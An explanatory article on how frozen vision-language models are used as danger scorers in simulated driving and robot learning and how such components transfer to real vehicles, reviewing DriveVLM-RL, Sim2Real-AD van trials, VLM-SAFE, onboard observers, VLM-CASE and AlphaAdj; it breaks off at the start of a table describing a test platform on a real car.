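# Moving frozen vision-language safety components from simulation to vehicles and robots

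## What a frozen vision-language safety component does

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text together, so it can judge how well a picture fits a description or answer questions about the picture. Some designers of driving and robot systems use a VLM as a safety component. They freeze it, meaning they keep its weights unchanged after general training, and use it to continuously estimate how dangerous the scene looks.

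When the back of a lorry fills most of a car's camera frame, the model scores how closely the frame matches the sentence "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". It also scores the frame against a sentence about a car that keeps to its lane. If the crash score rises while the lane score falls, the system has a sign of trouble without needing a dedicated lorry detector. The crash sentence comes from the list that Tetteh and Fleming used in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) for a simulated car in traffic. Nearly all the evidence about such components comes from simulators, and researchers disagree about how to move one to a physical machine.

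### How CLIP scores a frame

Tetteh and Fleming's model is CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues published in 2021. It has two encoders. One turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned pictures pushed the vectors of a picture and its own caption towards the same direction and pushed mismatched pairs apart. To ask how well a sentence fits a picture is therefore to ask how nearly the two vectors point the same way, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

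similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

In a simplified example with three numbers per vector, the frame is (2, 1, 2), the crash sentence is (1, 2, 2) and the lane sentence is (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. The dot product of the frame and the crash sentence is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 3 × 3, gives a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. The dot product of the frame and the lane sentence is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, which gives a similarity of 4/9, or 0.44, so the frame fits the crash sentence better.

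Tetteh and Fleming write four sentences for safe states and four for dangerous ones. They average the similarities within each group, then add one and halve the result to get prompt scores on a 0-to-1 scale. The margin is the safe average minus the dangerous one, which in the toy example is −0.44 before rescaling. CLIP has to encode the sentences only once, so each new frame needs just one pass through the image encoder and eight short multiplications.

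Real scores lie much closer together than the toy ones. Tetteh and Fleming's earlier paper, *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), shows three frames from a racing simulator. The danger score is 0.619 on an open track, 0.622 on a track with some obstacles, and 0.634 with a barrel directly in the car's path. Before rescaling, the similarities are about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.27. The scores for the open track and the barrel differ by only 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1. A score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other frames from the same camera, using the same sentences, so 0.63 does not mean a 63% chance of a crash.

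Larger models can also score a frame by answering a question about it. In a side experiment, Tetteh and Fleming replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. They asked it whether the frame showed "driving danger or imminent collision" and used the probability of a yes as the danger score.

### Learning under a cost budget

These experiments use the score in constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the policy picks an action at every step, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A simulated car might earn reward for progress along the road. If it learns from this reward alone, it will collide whenever a collision reduces its progress less than avoiding one would.

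The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on it, the budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the standard form of the problem:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected total reward of an episode (one run from start to finish), J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's racing simulator, each step in contact with a barrier adds 1 to the cost, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25.

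As *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) notes, that budget limits the expected cost of an episode but not the cost at any single state. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and spends 250 steps against the barrier in the tenth averages exactly 25 and meets the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming also report a catastrophe rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the budget, which counts the tenth episode.

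The learner handles the constraint by putting a price on cost. In the common method, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, it trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes the learner adjusts the price:

new λ = λ + η × (J_C − d), but never below 0

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. With η at 0.035, a budget of 25 and a measured cost of 45, the multiplier rises by 0.7, so each step of contact takes a further 0.7 off the reward. If the cost later drops to 20, the multiplier falls by 0.175. Implementations often depart from this rule. Tetteh and Fleming pass the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps. Two of their runs overshot the budget by about 45 and 150 in the first round, and the multiplier rose by 0.035 in both.

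An example from outside robotics shows that complying with a constraint can reduce profit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a factory that earns profit under a carbon budget of 31.35. Without the constraint, the learner earns a return of 257.8 and emits 99.1. With it, the multiplier rises from zero to about 1.40, emissions fall to 28.4, and the return falls to 178.4.

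None of this stops a particular collision. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* explains that the multiplier adds up past violations, which tends to make the cost swing above and below the budget. A policy can also break the constraint before the multiplier settles. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter, which blocks an unsafe command when the policy issues it, and adds that physical systems often need further safeguards both in training and in use.

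Another weakness, the one that drew attention to VLMs, is that in common driving benchmarks the cost stays at zero until the car touches something. The racing simulator runs at 25 steps a second, so a car one second from a barrier still has 25 steps of zero cost ahead of it, the same as a car on an empty straight. The learner gets an indirect signal from its cost critic, a second network that estimates future cost. The critic can learn to predict higher cost in the states that lead to a collision, but it needs collisions to learn from. The multiplier adjusts even more slowly. In Tetteh and Fleming's September runs, it changes once every 20,000 steps, or about 13 minutes of simulated racing.

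A camera image may show a barrier well before the vehicle hits it. If a frozen model's danger score rises in those frames, the learner gets an early signal at every step. This requires the score to change before contact and the learning rule to preserve the timing, which is lost when averaging over thousands of steps. Tetteh and Fleming claimed in June that CLIP gave such advance warning, but they withdrew the claim in September after finding no sign of the warning on the one racing track where they tested for it.

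### Where the model sits

What a designer has to worry about at deployment depends on the job the VLM does, and there are three main possibilities.

The component can supply a training signal for a separate policy. In Tetteh and Fleming's method, VLM-Safe-RL, the policy drives in a traffic simulator using a vector of 259 measurements, not images. CLIP separately scores rendered frames, and those scores adjust the reward and the multiplier. After training, the policy can drive without CLIP. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) use the same separation in *Sim2Real-AD* to move a simulator-trained policy into a full-size Ford van. They discard the VLM after training and deploy only a light network. Removing the VLM eliminates its run-time latency, and a new camera cannot affect its scores. But if those scores rewarded the wrong behaviour in the simulator, the policy will keep that behaviour until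 it is retrained. The policy must also handle a real vehicle's sensors and brakes without the VLM's help.

The VLM can instead run on the machine as a monitor or adviser. It scores live frames, and its output slows the vehicle, raises an alarm or tightens the limits of a conventional controller. Tetteh and Fleming cite a 2026 system by Jeffrey Chen and Rohan Chandra in which a VLM adjusts a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a controller inside a safe region. Every deployment problem applies to this use. The camera's images may not resemble those used to set the alarm level, so a level that worked in simulation may trigger the alarm constantly on a real street, or never. The score also describes the scene at the time the frame was captured, so a correct warning may arrive too late to brake.

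The VLM can also be the policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and instructions and outputs the robot's actions directly, so any delay in the model delays control. Huang and colleagues consider real-time control with such large models infeasible unless engineers separate the slow reasoning from the fast control. VLAs are also not frozen in the sense used here, because their makers train them further on robot data. SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a safety constraint to that training. Tetteh and Fleming reported in June that SafeVLA needs more than seven billion parameters and some 800,000 demonstrations, while their version of CLIP has about 150 million parameters and needs no demonstrations.

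### The gap between simulator and machine

A policy or score that works in simulation can fail on hardware because of what engineers call the sim-to-real gap. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the difference between the simulated and real environments from the difference in how well a given policy performs in each. According to the survey, no simulator can match the world exactly, and successful transfer does not require it. Most of the environmental difference is in observations and dynamics.

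The observation gap is the difference between what a policy observes in simulation and what real sensors deliver. Huang and colleagues start from driving policies that receive a complete, error-free overhead map of the scene, with 14 layers for things such as road and vehicles. A real van has a forward camera with noise, blind spots and a limited field of view, and software must reconstruct the map from its images. *Physical AI* (2026) lists less obvious sources of the gap, including camera calibration, timing, and depth sensors that lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces. The gap is extreme in the traffic experiments behind the crash sentence. According to the September paper, CLIP scored a top-down view of the traffic there, and no car has a camera with that view.

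The dynamics gap is a difference in how two systems, simulated or real, respond to the same command. The same steering command turns two vehicles differently if their wheelbase, steering ratio, tyres or actuator delays differ. For robot arms, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists friction, backlash, contact and the deformation of objects. It rates such effects as harder to remove than errors in the robot's geometry, which careful modelling can often reduce. To look for the gap, *Physical AI* recommends replaying one sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware and comparing the responses. Typical symptoms are overshoot and unexpected slipping.

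The observation gap and the dynamics gap make each other worse. An unfamiliar image leads to a poor command, the vehicle carries it out differently from the simulated one, and the next image is even less familiar. The observation gap changes the score a frozen safety model produces, while the dynamics gap affects how useful that score is. For example, a danger score that rises half a second before contact might be enough warning for a light simulated car but too little for a loaded van, even though the score is correct in both cases.

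*Physical AI* also describes an objective gap, where success in the simulator is not success in reality. The cost budget is an example. An allowance of 25 steps in contact is a usable training target in the traffic simulator because a collision does not end the episode, but on a road the first step in contact is already an accident.

### What remained open in June 2026

Tetteh and Fleming's June paper discusses physical deployment in one paragraph, which lists two open problems. The first is prompt shift, in which the meaning of a prompt score changes when the wording, camera images or task differ from those used to tune it. The second is worst-case latency, the longest the model can take to return a score. A controller that runs 25 times a second has 40 milliseconds per step, and a low average latency does not help on a step that overruns. The latency problem arises only if CLIP keeps scoring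 frames aboard the machine, which a policy trained by their method does not need.

They propose handling prompt shift by recalibrating the component at each deployment, which means resetting its thresholds or scales with data from the new place and leaving its weights alone. When a score arrives late, they propose reusing the last one. Recalibration is also a third problem, because somebody has to collect the data for every new vehicle, camera and site, and has to know which faults new thresholds can correct. This is true even with a method such as conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from examples so that the error rate stays below a chosen level.

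There are three main alternatives to keeping the frozen model unchanged and recalibrating it for each new setting, as the June paper proposes. Huang and colleagues would use the model only in training and leave it off the vehicle. Others would keep a slow model on board to advise a fast controller that never waits for it. SafeVLA drops the frozen model and uses robot data to train the safety behaviour into the robot's own policy.

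## The case for using the model only in training

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison use the VLM only in the simulator, where it helps compute the reward. The vehicle runs without it, which avoids both prompt shift and worst-case latency.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for removing the VLM after training. A large VLM takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to produce one answer, but vehicle control needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. Such models also hallucinate, describing things that are not in the image, and a hallucination in a live command can cause a crash. The timing argument applies mainly to large models that generate text and is weaker for the small version of CLIP that Tetteh and Fleming use.

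### How the VLM shapes the reward

DriveVLM-RL trains its policy in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic. CLIP compares an overhead image of the scene with two fixed sentences, "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". The static score is half the first similarity minus half the second.

A dynamic score covers people and animals. An object detector searches the front-camera image for eleven classes: person, bicycle, motorcycle and eight animals, including dogs and giraffes. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM that generates text, describes the risk based on the last few frames, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then scores the camera frame against that description, and the method adds the result to the static score.

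The method converts the sum into a target speed. It clips the sum to a range such as −0.1 to 0.2, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies by the top speed. With a top speed of 35 km/h, a sum of 0.05 gives a target of 17.5 km/h and a sum of −0.07 gives 3.5 km/h. The reward is highest when the policy drives at the target speed in the middle of its lane, without weaving. A collision brings a large penalty instead.

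Training doesn't require rewards in real time. The simulator stores each step with a blank reward and continues without waiting, while a separate process uses Qwen3-VL to fill in the rewards at about one step a second.

At the end of training, DriveVLM-RL collided in 19% of episodes, averaged over three runs, compared with 41% for VLM-RL, the group's earlier method, which uses only the two CLIP sentences. A low collision rate alone proves little, because a policy can achieve one by hardly moving. Another method, LORD, learned to do this and collided in 6% of episodes, but it completed only 0.72 routes per episode, compared with 3.97 for DriveVLM-RL. DriveVLM-RL's collision rate also stayed low when Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty, so the VLM-based reward does carry some information about danger.

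The advantage was less clear on ten test routes. DriveVLM-RL had a success rate of 57%, compared with 40% for VLM-RL, and it collided at much lower speeds, averaging 1.75 km/h compared with 10.09 km/h. But it collided twice as often, averaging 0.20 collisions per route compared with 0.10.

### From one camera to an overhead map

To move this policy to a real vehicle, Huang and colleagues must address both the observation gap and the dynamics gap. In Sim2Real-AD, they change the source of the policy's overhead map and the meaning of its steering and throttle commands, then train the policy with both changes in place.

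The map now comes from a single front camera. SegFormer-B0, a small segmentation network, labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The researchers use it as trained on an existing set of street images, without adapting it to CARLA or to the van. Inverse perspective mapping then works out where each labelled road pixel lies on the ground. For a level camera at height h above flat ground, a pixel at an angle θ below the horizon shows a point at

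distance = h / tan θ

The van's camera is 1.7 metres up, so a pixel 18.8° below the horizon shows road 5 metres away, and a pixel 4.9° below shows road 20 metres away. If the camera tilts by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the 5-metre estimate is off by about 15 centimetres and the 20-metre estimate by about 2 metres. Slopes cause similar errors.

The output is a map of a 20-metre square in 14 layers, with cells about 10 centimetres wide. Huang and colleagues compared 200 of these maps with the simulator's true ones, using intersection over union, which for road is the area that both maps mark as road divided by the area that either marks as road. Road scored 0.35, largely because the camera-based maps marked 51% of the square as road when the true share was 31%. Lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights all scored below 0.01. Those layers are a poor guide to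 where things are, though they are not necessarily empty, since a car drawn two metres from its true position may not overlap it at all.

The researchers answer that the policy trains on these flawed maps and that the maps are at least steady. In 163 frames from the van, the road areas in successive frames overlapped by 0.944 on average. Steady maps prevent jerky steering, but they can still be wrong.

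### From policy outputs to the van's controls

The new policy outputs a path curvature and a desired speed, and a separate controller turns these into commands for the particular vehicle. For steering it uses the bicycle model, which treats the vehicle as having one front and one rear wheel:

steering angle = arctan(wheelbase × curvature)

A curve with a radius of 20 metres has a curvature of 0.05 per metre. To follow it, the simulator's car, with a wheelbase of 2.875 metres, needs a steering angle of 8.2°, or 12% of its 70° maximum. The van's wheelbase is 3.67 metres, so it needs 10.4°, or 27% of its 38.5° maximum. If the policy sent the simulator's 12% command straight to the van, the van would follow a curve with a radius of about 47 metres and leave the road.

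Speed goes through a PID controller, which sets throttle and brake from the current speed error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

Huang and colleagues first tried to introduce the new maps and commands together, but training became unstable, so they split it into two phases. For about a million steps, the policy learns the new commands while still receiving perfect maps. For another 500,000 steps, it receives maps made from the simulator's camera images. Both phases use the VLM-based reward.

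The loop on the van runs 20 times a second, which allows 50 milliseconds per cycle. Computation averaged 26.8 milliseconds per frame over 300 frames. The policy took 2.0 milliseconds of that, and map-making took most of the rest. These figures exclude the time to capture camera images and send commands. Qwen3-VL took 580 milliseconds for one step on the same processor.

A safety layer checks the commands before they reach the van. It caps the speed at 15 km/h, limits how fast the steering can change, and brakes if the camera stops delivering frames or the van leaves a permitted area. A human safety driver can take over at any time.

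### What the transfer bound guarantees

Huang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how well the policy does on the road:

real return ≥ simulated return − L_r L_π ε_seg / (1 − γ) − L_r v² T² ε_pid / (2(1 − γ)) − 2 R_max D / (1 − γ)²

The return is the expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ, here 0.98. The first loss comes from the map. ε_seg is the average difference between simulated and real maps, L_π limits how sharply the policy's output can change with the map, and L_r limits how sharply the reward can change with the vehicle's state. The second loss comes from the controls, where ε_pid is the largest curvature error, v is the top speed and T is the time horizon. The third comes from the remaining difference between observations in the second training phase and those on the road. D measures this difference as a total variation distance, which is 0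 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. R_max is the largest possible reward.

The second term helps explain the speed cap. A curvature error of 0.001 per metre, left uncorrected for ten seconds, can move the van sideways by 0.9 metres at 15 km/h and by 4.7 metres at 35 km/h.

The third term makes the bound very weak. With γ at 0.98, any return lies between −50 R_max and 50 R_max, so two returns differ by at most 100 R_max. The third term is 5,000 R_max times D, which reaches that limit when D is 0.02. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless simulated and real observations are almost identically distributed.

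The proof also relies on the doubtful assumption that the reward changes gradually with the vehicle's state. Huang and colleagues count a collision indicator among the signals that meet this condition, but that indicator jumps from 0 to 1 on contact. Even where the bound holds, it concerns the VLM-guided reward, so a policy can transfer perfectly and still drive badly if that reward is wrong about what is dangerous.

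### Success rates in the simulator

The evidence for the method therefore has to come from driving tests. Huang and colleagues tested each stage on ten CARLA routes in the town where they trained the policy.

| Configuration | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, perfect maps | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| New commands, perfect maps | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| New commands, camera-based maps, two-phase training | 0.27 | 0.30 |
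| Original policy given camera-based maps without adaptation | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The full method loses more than half of the original success rate. The researchers describe its gain over the unadapted policy as a 35% relative improvement, but that is about two more successes in 30 episodes, and it came with more collisions. Of the full method's 22 failures, 13 were red-light violations and nine were collisions. In four towns that the policy had not trained in, success fell to between 0 and 10% for both the full method and the original policy with perfect maps. Huang and colleagues reasonably attribute that drop to training in a single town.

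### Trials on the Ford van

On 23 December 2025, the researchers drove a full-size Ford E-Transit on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, without changing the policy's weights after simulation. They ran each scenario 20 times with DriveVLM-RL and 20 times with VLM-RL, using the same maps and controls for both.

| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car that varies its speed | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
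| Passing a static obstacle | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Responding to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near the crossing | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

A trial counted as a success only if the van finished without human help and within the time allowed. In the stop-sign scenario, the safety driver intervened in 4 of the DriveVLM-RL trials and 16 of the VLM-RL trials.

Preparing the van took about 30 minutes. The longest jobs were calibrating the camera with a checkerboard, which took about 15 minutes, and tuning the speed controller on a straight road, which took about 10. The remaining measurements came from a tape measure and the vehicle manual. The van follows stored GPS points, so the route also had to be recorded, which took another five minutes. The procedure needs no training data, and there is no danger threshold to adjust because the van doesn't use a danger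 score.

These success rates are higher than those in the simulator because the tasks were easier, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They call the trials a proof of concept from one vehicle, one site and one day. Four interventions in 20 trials are compatible with a true intervention rate between about 8% and 42%, so the 75% is not a measure of road safety.

The comparison between the two policies is more informative, at least for the obstacle and the stop sign, where the gaps are too large to be due to chance alone. The researchers plausibly attribute these gaps to the reward, but they transferred only one policy for each reward, so a lucky or unlucky training run could explain part of the difference.

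It is unclear how much of the van's stopping in the live trials came from the DriveVLM-RL policy. In a separate replay test, the researchers fed recorded frames to the policy without moving the van. When the detector found a hazard in the stop-sign recording, the policy's desired speed fell from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h. A van that obeyed such a command would not stop for a pedestrian, yet in the live trials it usually did. Huang and colleagues caution that replaying single frames only approximates live driving. Their pseudocode also includes an emergency brake for obstacles within a set radius, which could have contributed to the stops. Both policies had this brake, so it does not explain the difference between them.

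### VLM-SAFE and the learned safety predictor

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, remove the VLM even earlier, before the policy starts to learn. They use a Qwen model with eight billion parameters to give each front-camera frame of recorded CARLA driving a safety score α, from 0 for an imminent crash to 1 for an empty road. They then train a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, to predict α as well. The policy learns from the futures that the world model predicts, using safety scores from its small α predictor.

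The score controls how strongly the policy learns to pursue reward in a given state:

weight = (ε + (1 − ε)α) × exp(βA)

A is the reward advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice in that state. β sets how much that advantage counts, and ε keeps the weight above zero. A low α weakens the pursuit of reward without changing which action ranks highest, and a Lagrange multiplier handles cost separately. The policy makes no VLM calls when it drives. An engineer could keep the predictor on board as an alarm that needs little compute, but Qu and colleagues use it to shape learning and do not present it as a separate monitor.

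In all six groups of driving tasks, the system had a lower average cost with VLM guidance than without it, such as 18.75 versus 21.59 on a four-lane road. However, the spread between runs was often as large as the improvement. The policy also often failed to finish its route, with arrival rates between 1% and 52%. On the four-lane road, VLM-SAFE arrived in 20% of episodes, while a conventional offline method arrived in 59%. All the tests were in simulation.

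### Mistakes that remain after the VLM is gone

The VLM in VLM-SAFE produced some bad labels. Qu and colleagues found that its safety score could stay high when the simulator's cost signal showed that a collision was imminent or had already happened. They suggest that the VLM is poor at recognising accidents in simulated scenes. They also note that the data came from expert drivers, who rarely crashed, so many of the collisions were from behind, where the front camera could not see them.

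Qu and colleagues cap the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost exceeds 0.9. On the scale in their prompt, 0.4 is the score for a yellow light. If ε were 0.1, a state with that score would still receive 46% of the full learning weight. The correction also relies on the simulator to identify the states that the VLM missed, and a real road provides no such signal. Qu and colleagues reply that these cases are rare, that the score follows risk in most situations, and that the results are worse without it. This is a fair defence of using the VLM in training to improve average performance, but it is less reassuring about the moments just before a crash.

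In DriveVLM-RL, a scoring error changes the target speed directly. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the dynamic score is zero and the reward may favour driving on at normal speed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such misses can happen in bad weather, when something blocks the view, or when a hazard falls outside the eleven classes. The method then falls back on the static score, which they describe as a baseline assessment. The collision penalty also corrects some errors, provided the policy crashes often enough in the simulator to learn from the crashes.

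In the VLM-RL trials, the van repeatedly failed to yield at the stop sign, perhaps because the reward was weak. Since the policy was fixed, only the safety driver could correct the error. But a fixed policy is easier to test before release than one that depends on a VLM's live answers, because a new prompt cannot change its behaviour.

With the VLM removed, the segmentation network must still handle new cameras, weather and streets. Huang and colleagues trace the red-light violations and collisions in simulation to noisy segmentation maps. They point out that SegFormer worked on winter streets in Madison without adaptation, and that engineers can replace it with a stronger network without retraining the policy. The claim about retraining is hard to reconcile with their explanation that the policy tolerates poor maps because it trained on maps with those particular errors. A better network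 would make different errors, and the policy might need more training to handle them.

The fixed list of map layers creates a harder problem. A ladder on the road has no layer, so the segmentation network must label it as something else or leave it out. With a VLM on board, an operator could add a sentence about objects on the road, although the resulting score might not be reliable. The policy has no comparable input. It may avoid an unfamiliar object if the map shows the object as an obstacle, but otherwise the safety layer or the driver has to deal with it.

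During the van trials, Huang and colleagues ran the VLM-based reward on live images for study only, without connecting it to the controls. In their stop-sign example, the VLM identified the pedestrian and the reward turned negative. Qwen3-VL's 580-millisecond delay makes it too slow to be part of a control loop that runs 20 times a second, but it can still run alongside one.

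## The case for a slow model on board beside a fast controller

When a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the lanes around it may still be clear, so a system that checks only for free space might not turn back. The robotaxi company Waymo uses this example in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) to explain why its driving system includes a VLM, which can prompt the car to take another route. Engineers cannot list every such hazard before release, so supporters of an onboard VLM conclude that it has to see the live scene.

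Designers run the vision-language model (VLM) asynchronously because it is too slow to steer. The controller computes a command on every cycle from the latest VLM output, without waiting for a new one. Designers disagree on how much authority that output should have.

### An observer that can stop the car

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) let the VLM take control from the normal driving software. They use Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which NVIDIA made by training Qwen2.5-VL further on robotics data, and do not train it for this task. The model receives five camera frames covering five seconds and a prompt asking whether the scene is normal. It answers "Normal" or "Anomaly" once or twice a second, and a confident "Anomaly" hands the car to a separate fail-safe system.

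The researchers tested the model on 224 video clips made for the hazard perception part of the British driving test. They also quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and sometimes time. BF16 uses 16 bits per weight, INT8 uses eight and NF4 uses four.

| Format | Hazards caught, of 66 | False alarms, of 180 normal windows | Overall accuracy | Time per answer |
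|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 51 (77.3%) | 84 | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| INT8 | 50 (75.8%) | 81 | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
| NF4 | 7 (10.6%) | 18 | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

NF4 saved about 0.05 seconds, but recall, the share of real hazards that the model catches, fell to 10.6%. NF4 still had the highest overall accuracy in the table because most windows were normal, and a model that always answered "Normal" would have scored 73%. Tests on photographs would also have missed the problem, since NF4 did slightly better than INT8 on still images of damaged roads. Runwal and colleagues therefore rule out NF4 for video. They also report an answer time of about half a second with NVFP4, another four-bit format, but give no accuracy results for it, so an engineer would have to test it separately.

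Even the best version raised a false alarm in 47% of normal windows. With a new window every two seconds, as in the test, that would be about 840 false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving. The rate may be lower on ordinary roads than in clips chosen to show hazards, although Runwal and colleagues warn that scripted clips could also understate the problem.

One suggestion is to require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate from 47% to about 10%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a hazard in those three windows from 77% to 46%. Successive windows share some seconds of video, so their errors are probably not independent and the false-alarm rate would fall by less.

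The study sets targets using ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. At least 80% of alarms should be genuine, the observer should catch at least 90% of hazards, and each answer should arrive within a second, as checked by a watchdog timer. Runwal and colleagues say the system meets the alarm target, at 82.8%, but that figure comes from testing the NF4 version on still images. Damaged roads made up 79% of those images, so a model that flagged every image would have scored 79%. On video, only 38% of the BF16 version's alarms were genuine.

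The researchers accept that the observer misses too many hazards to be the only safety layer. They have not yet tried it on a vehicle, and they measured its speed on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card.

### Labels that set a controller's limits

A VLM can also change how the car drives without deciding when it stops. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to set the grip and visibility that a controller assumes. Every two seconds, Qwen3-VL-8B labels the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting in the front-camera image. A table converts these labels into a friction coefficient μ and a visibility score.

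The controller, VLM-CASE-MPC, runs 20 times a second, so it computes about 40 commands between updates. It uses model predictive control, which predicts the vehicle's motion a short way ahead, finds the best series of commands within set limits, applies the first and starts again. One limit is the total grip of the tyres:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here a_x is the acceleration from braking or speeding up, a_y is the sideways acceleration in a curve, and g is 9.81 m/s². On snow, with μ set to 0.2, the limit on combined acceleration is 1.96 m/s². A curve that uses 1.5 m/s² leaves 1.26 m/s² for braking. On a dry road, where μ is 0.8, the same curve leaves 7.7 m/s². The controller therefore slows before a snowy curve and keeps a longer gap to the car ahead. Poor visibility lengthens the gap further. At 90 km/h, the average gap grew from 36 metres in clear daylight to 66 metres on an unlit night.

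In the hardest CARLA test, where a car ahead braked sharply to a stop, VLM-CASE-MPC completed all 54 runs. The same controller with its limits fixed for a dry road in daylight completed 44, including only 9 of the 18 runs on snow. An earlier design, *VLM-MPC* (2024), in which the VLM sets the desired speed and following distance, completed 41. It also completed only 9 of the 18 snow runs, because it took curves too fast for the available grip. Its controller had no model of friction, so the VLM's advice to drive carefully was not enough.

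The controller with permanent dry-road limits also shows what would happen if the VLM kept answering "dry" on snow. Yang and colleagues say that a formal safety model bounds the car's motion at all times, but that bound is reliable only if the friction label is correct. The software checks that each answer uses the permitted labels, but a permitted label can still be wrong. Their paper also gives no rule for a late answer. *VLM-MPC* keeps using the last instruction until the next update.

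This VLM is also not frozen in the sense used here. Before further training, it got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) on 8,448 labelled CARLA images, which raised the figure to 98.3%. The test images came from the same simulator, with a snow texture laid over the road, so the result may not carry over to real snow.

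More importantly for the argument about unlisted hazards, this system uses only conditions from a fixed list. A small classifier trained to recognise dry, wet and snowy roads might supply the same friction value. The experiments show the benefit of adapting a controller to the road surface, but they do not test whether a VLM can recognise a condition that is not on the list. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed categories limit how the system can respond to other situations.

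### A caution score for a barrier function

In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) instead put an open question to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they use without further training. Their system, AlphaAdj, prompts the model to rate how strongly a robot should yield to whatever is in view, on a scale from 0 to 1.

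The answer adjusts a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is in a safe state and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller allows only commands that keep h from falling faster than a set rate, which shrinks as the robot nears that edge:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

A smaller α makes the robot more cautious. For each obstacle, h is the squared distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, minus the square of the smallest safe distance. If the centres are 2 metres apart and the smallest safe distance is 1 metre, h is 3. The robot may then head straight for the obstacle at up to 0.15 metres per second if α is 0.2, or up to 0.075 metres per second if α is 0.1.

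To save time, the software calculates the score from the VLM's probabilities for the first digit after the decimal point, without waiting for the VLM to write out its answer. It averages the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. If 4 and 5 are equally likely and no other digit is possible, the score is 0.45. The robot sends 12 images a second, and an answer takes 0.158 seconds on average. The controller runs 60 times a second throughout.

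A formula based only on distance and speed sets a cap on the α the controller may use. The VLM can lower α below this cap but cannot exceed it. If no new answer arrives for 1.8 seconds, the controller uses the cap alone. The software starts counting when the last answer arrives, so the image used for that answer is more than 1.8 seconds old by then. The fallback also removes any extra caution the VLM had added, so if the VLM fails while the robot is beside a person, α rises to the cap.

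In simulation, the robot passed a person with 1.55 metres of clearance and a harmless object in the same place with 1.14 metres. A controller using the cap alone left 0.96 metres for both. The VLM's scores were less distinct, at 0.36 for a cardboard box, 0.51 for a person and 0.55 for a hospital bed. Chen and Chandra defend the bed's score on the grounds that the prompt covers anything the robot should avoid crowding, and a bed can move.

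The extra clearance helped when a standing person began to walk. In a cluttered warehouse scene, AlphaAdj avoided contact in every trial, while the cap alone and two other adaptive controllers that did not use images hit the person every time. However, the robot might not need a VLM to get this clearance, because Chen and Chandra found that a fixed, cautious α gave a similar extra margin. When the obstacle was harmless, the cautious setting made the path 5.0% longer than with the cap alone, compared with 1.4% for AlphaAdj. They did not test the cautious setting with a moving person, so the only advantage they showed for AlphaAdj over it is a shorter path.

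Chen and Chandra also ran AlphaAdj on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. As the robot approached a person, the caution score rose, α fell and the robot went around the person. This shows that the system can work on hardware, but they do not report the number of trials or the clearance. They also found that the difference between the scores for people and objects can shrink as scenes become more complex.

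### A test platform on a real car

*A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for testing such systems on a full-size car, a 2019 Lexus hybrid. The platform divides the car's software and hardware into five levels, so researchers can change one level while keeping the others the same.

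| Level | Role on the car | What researchers can test |
|---|---|---|
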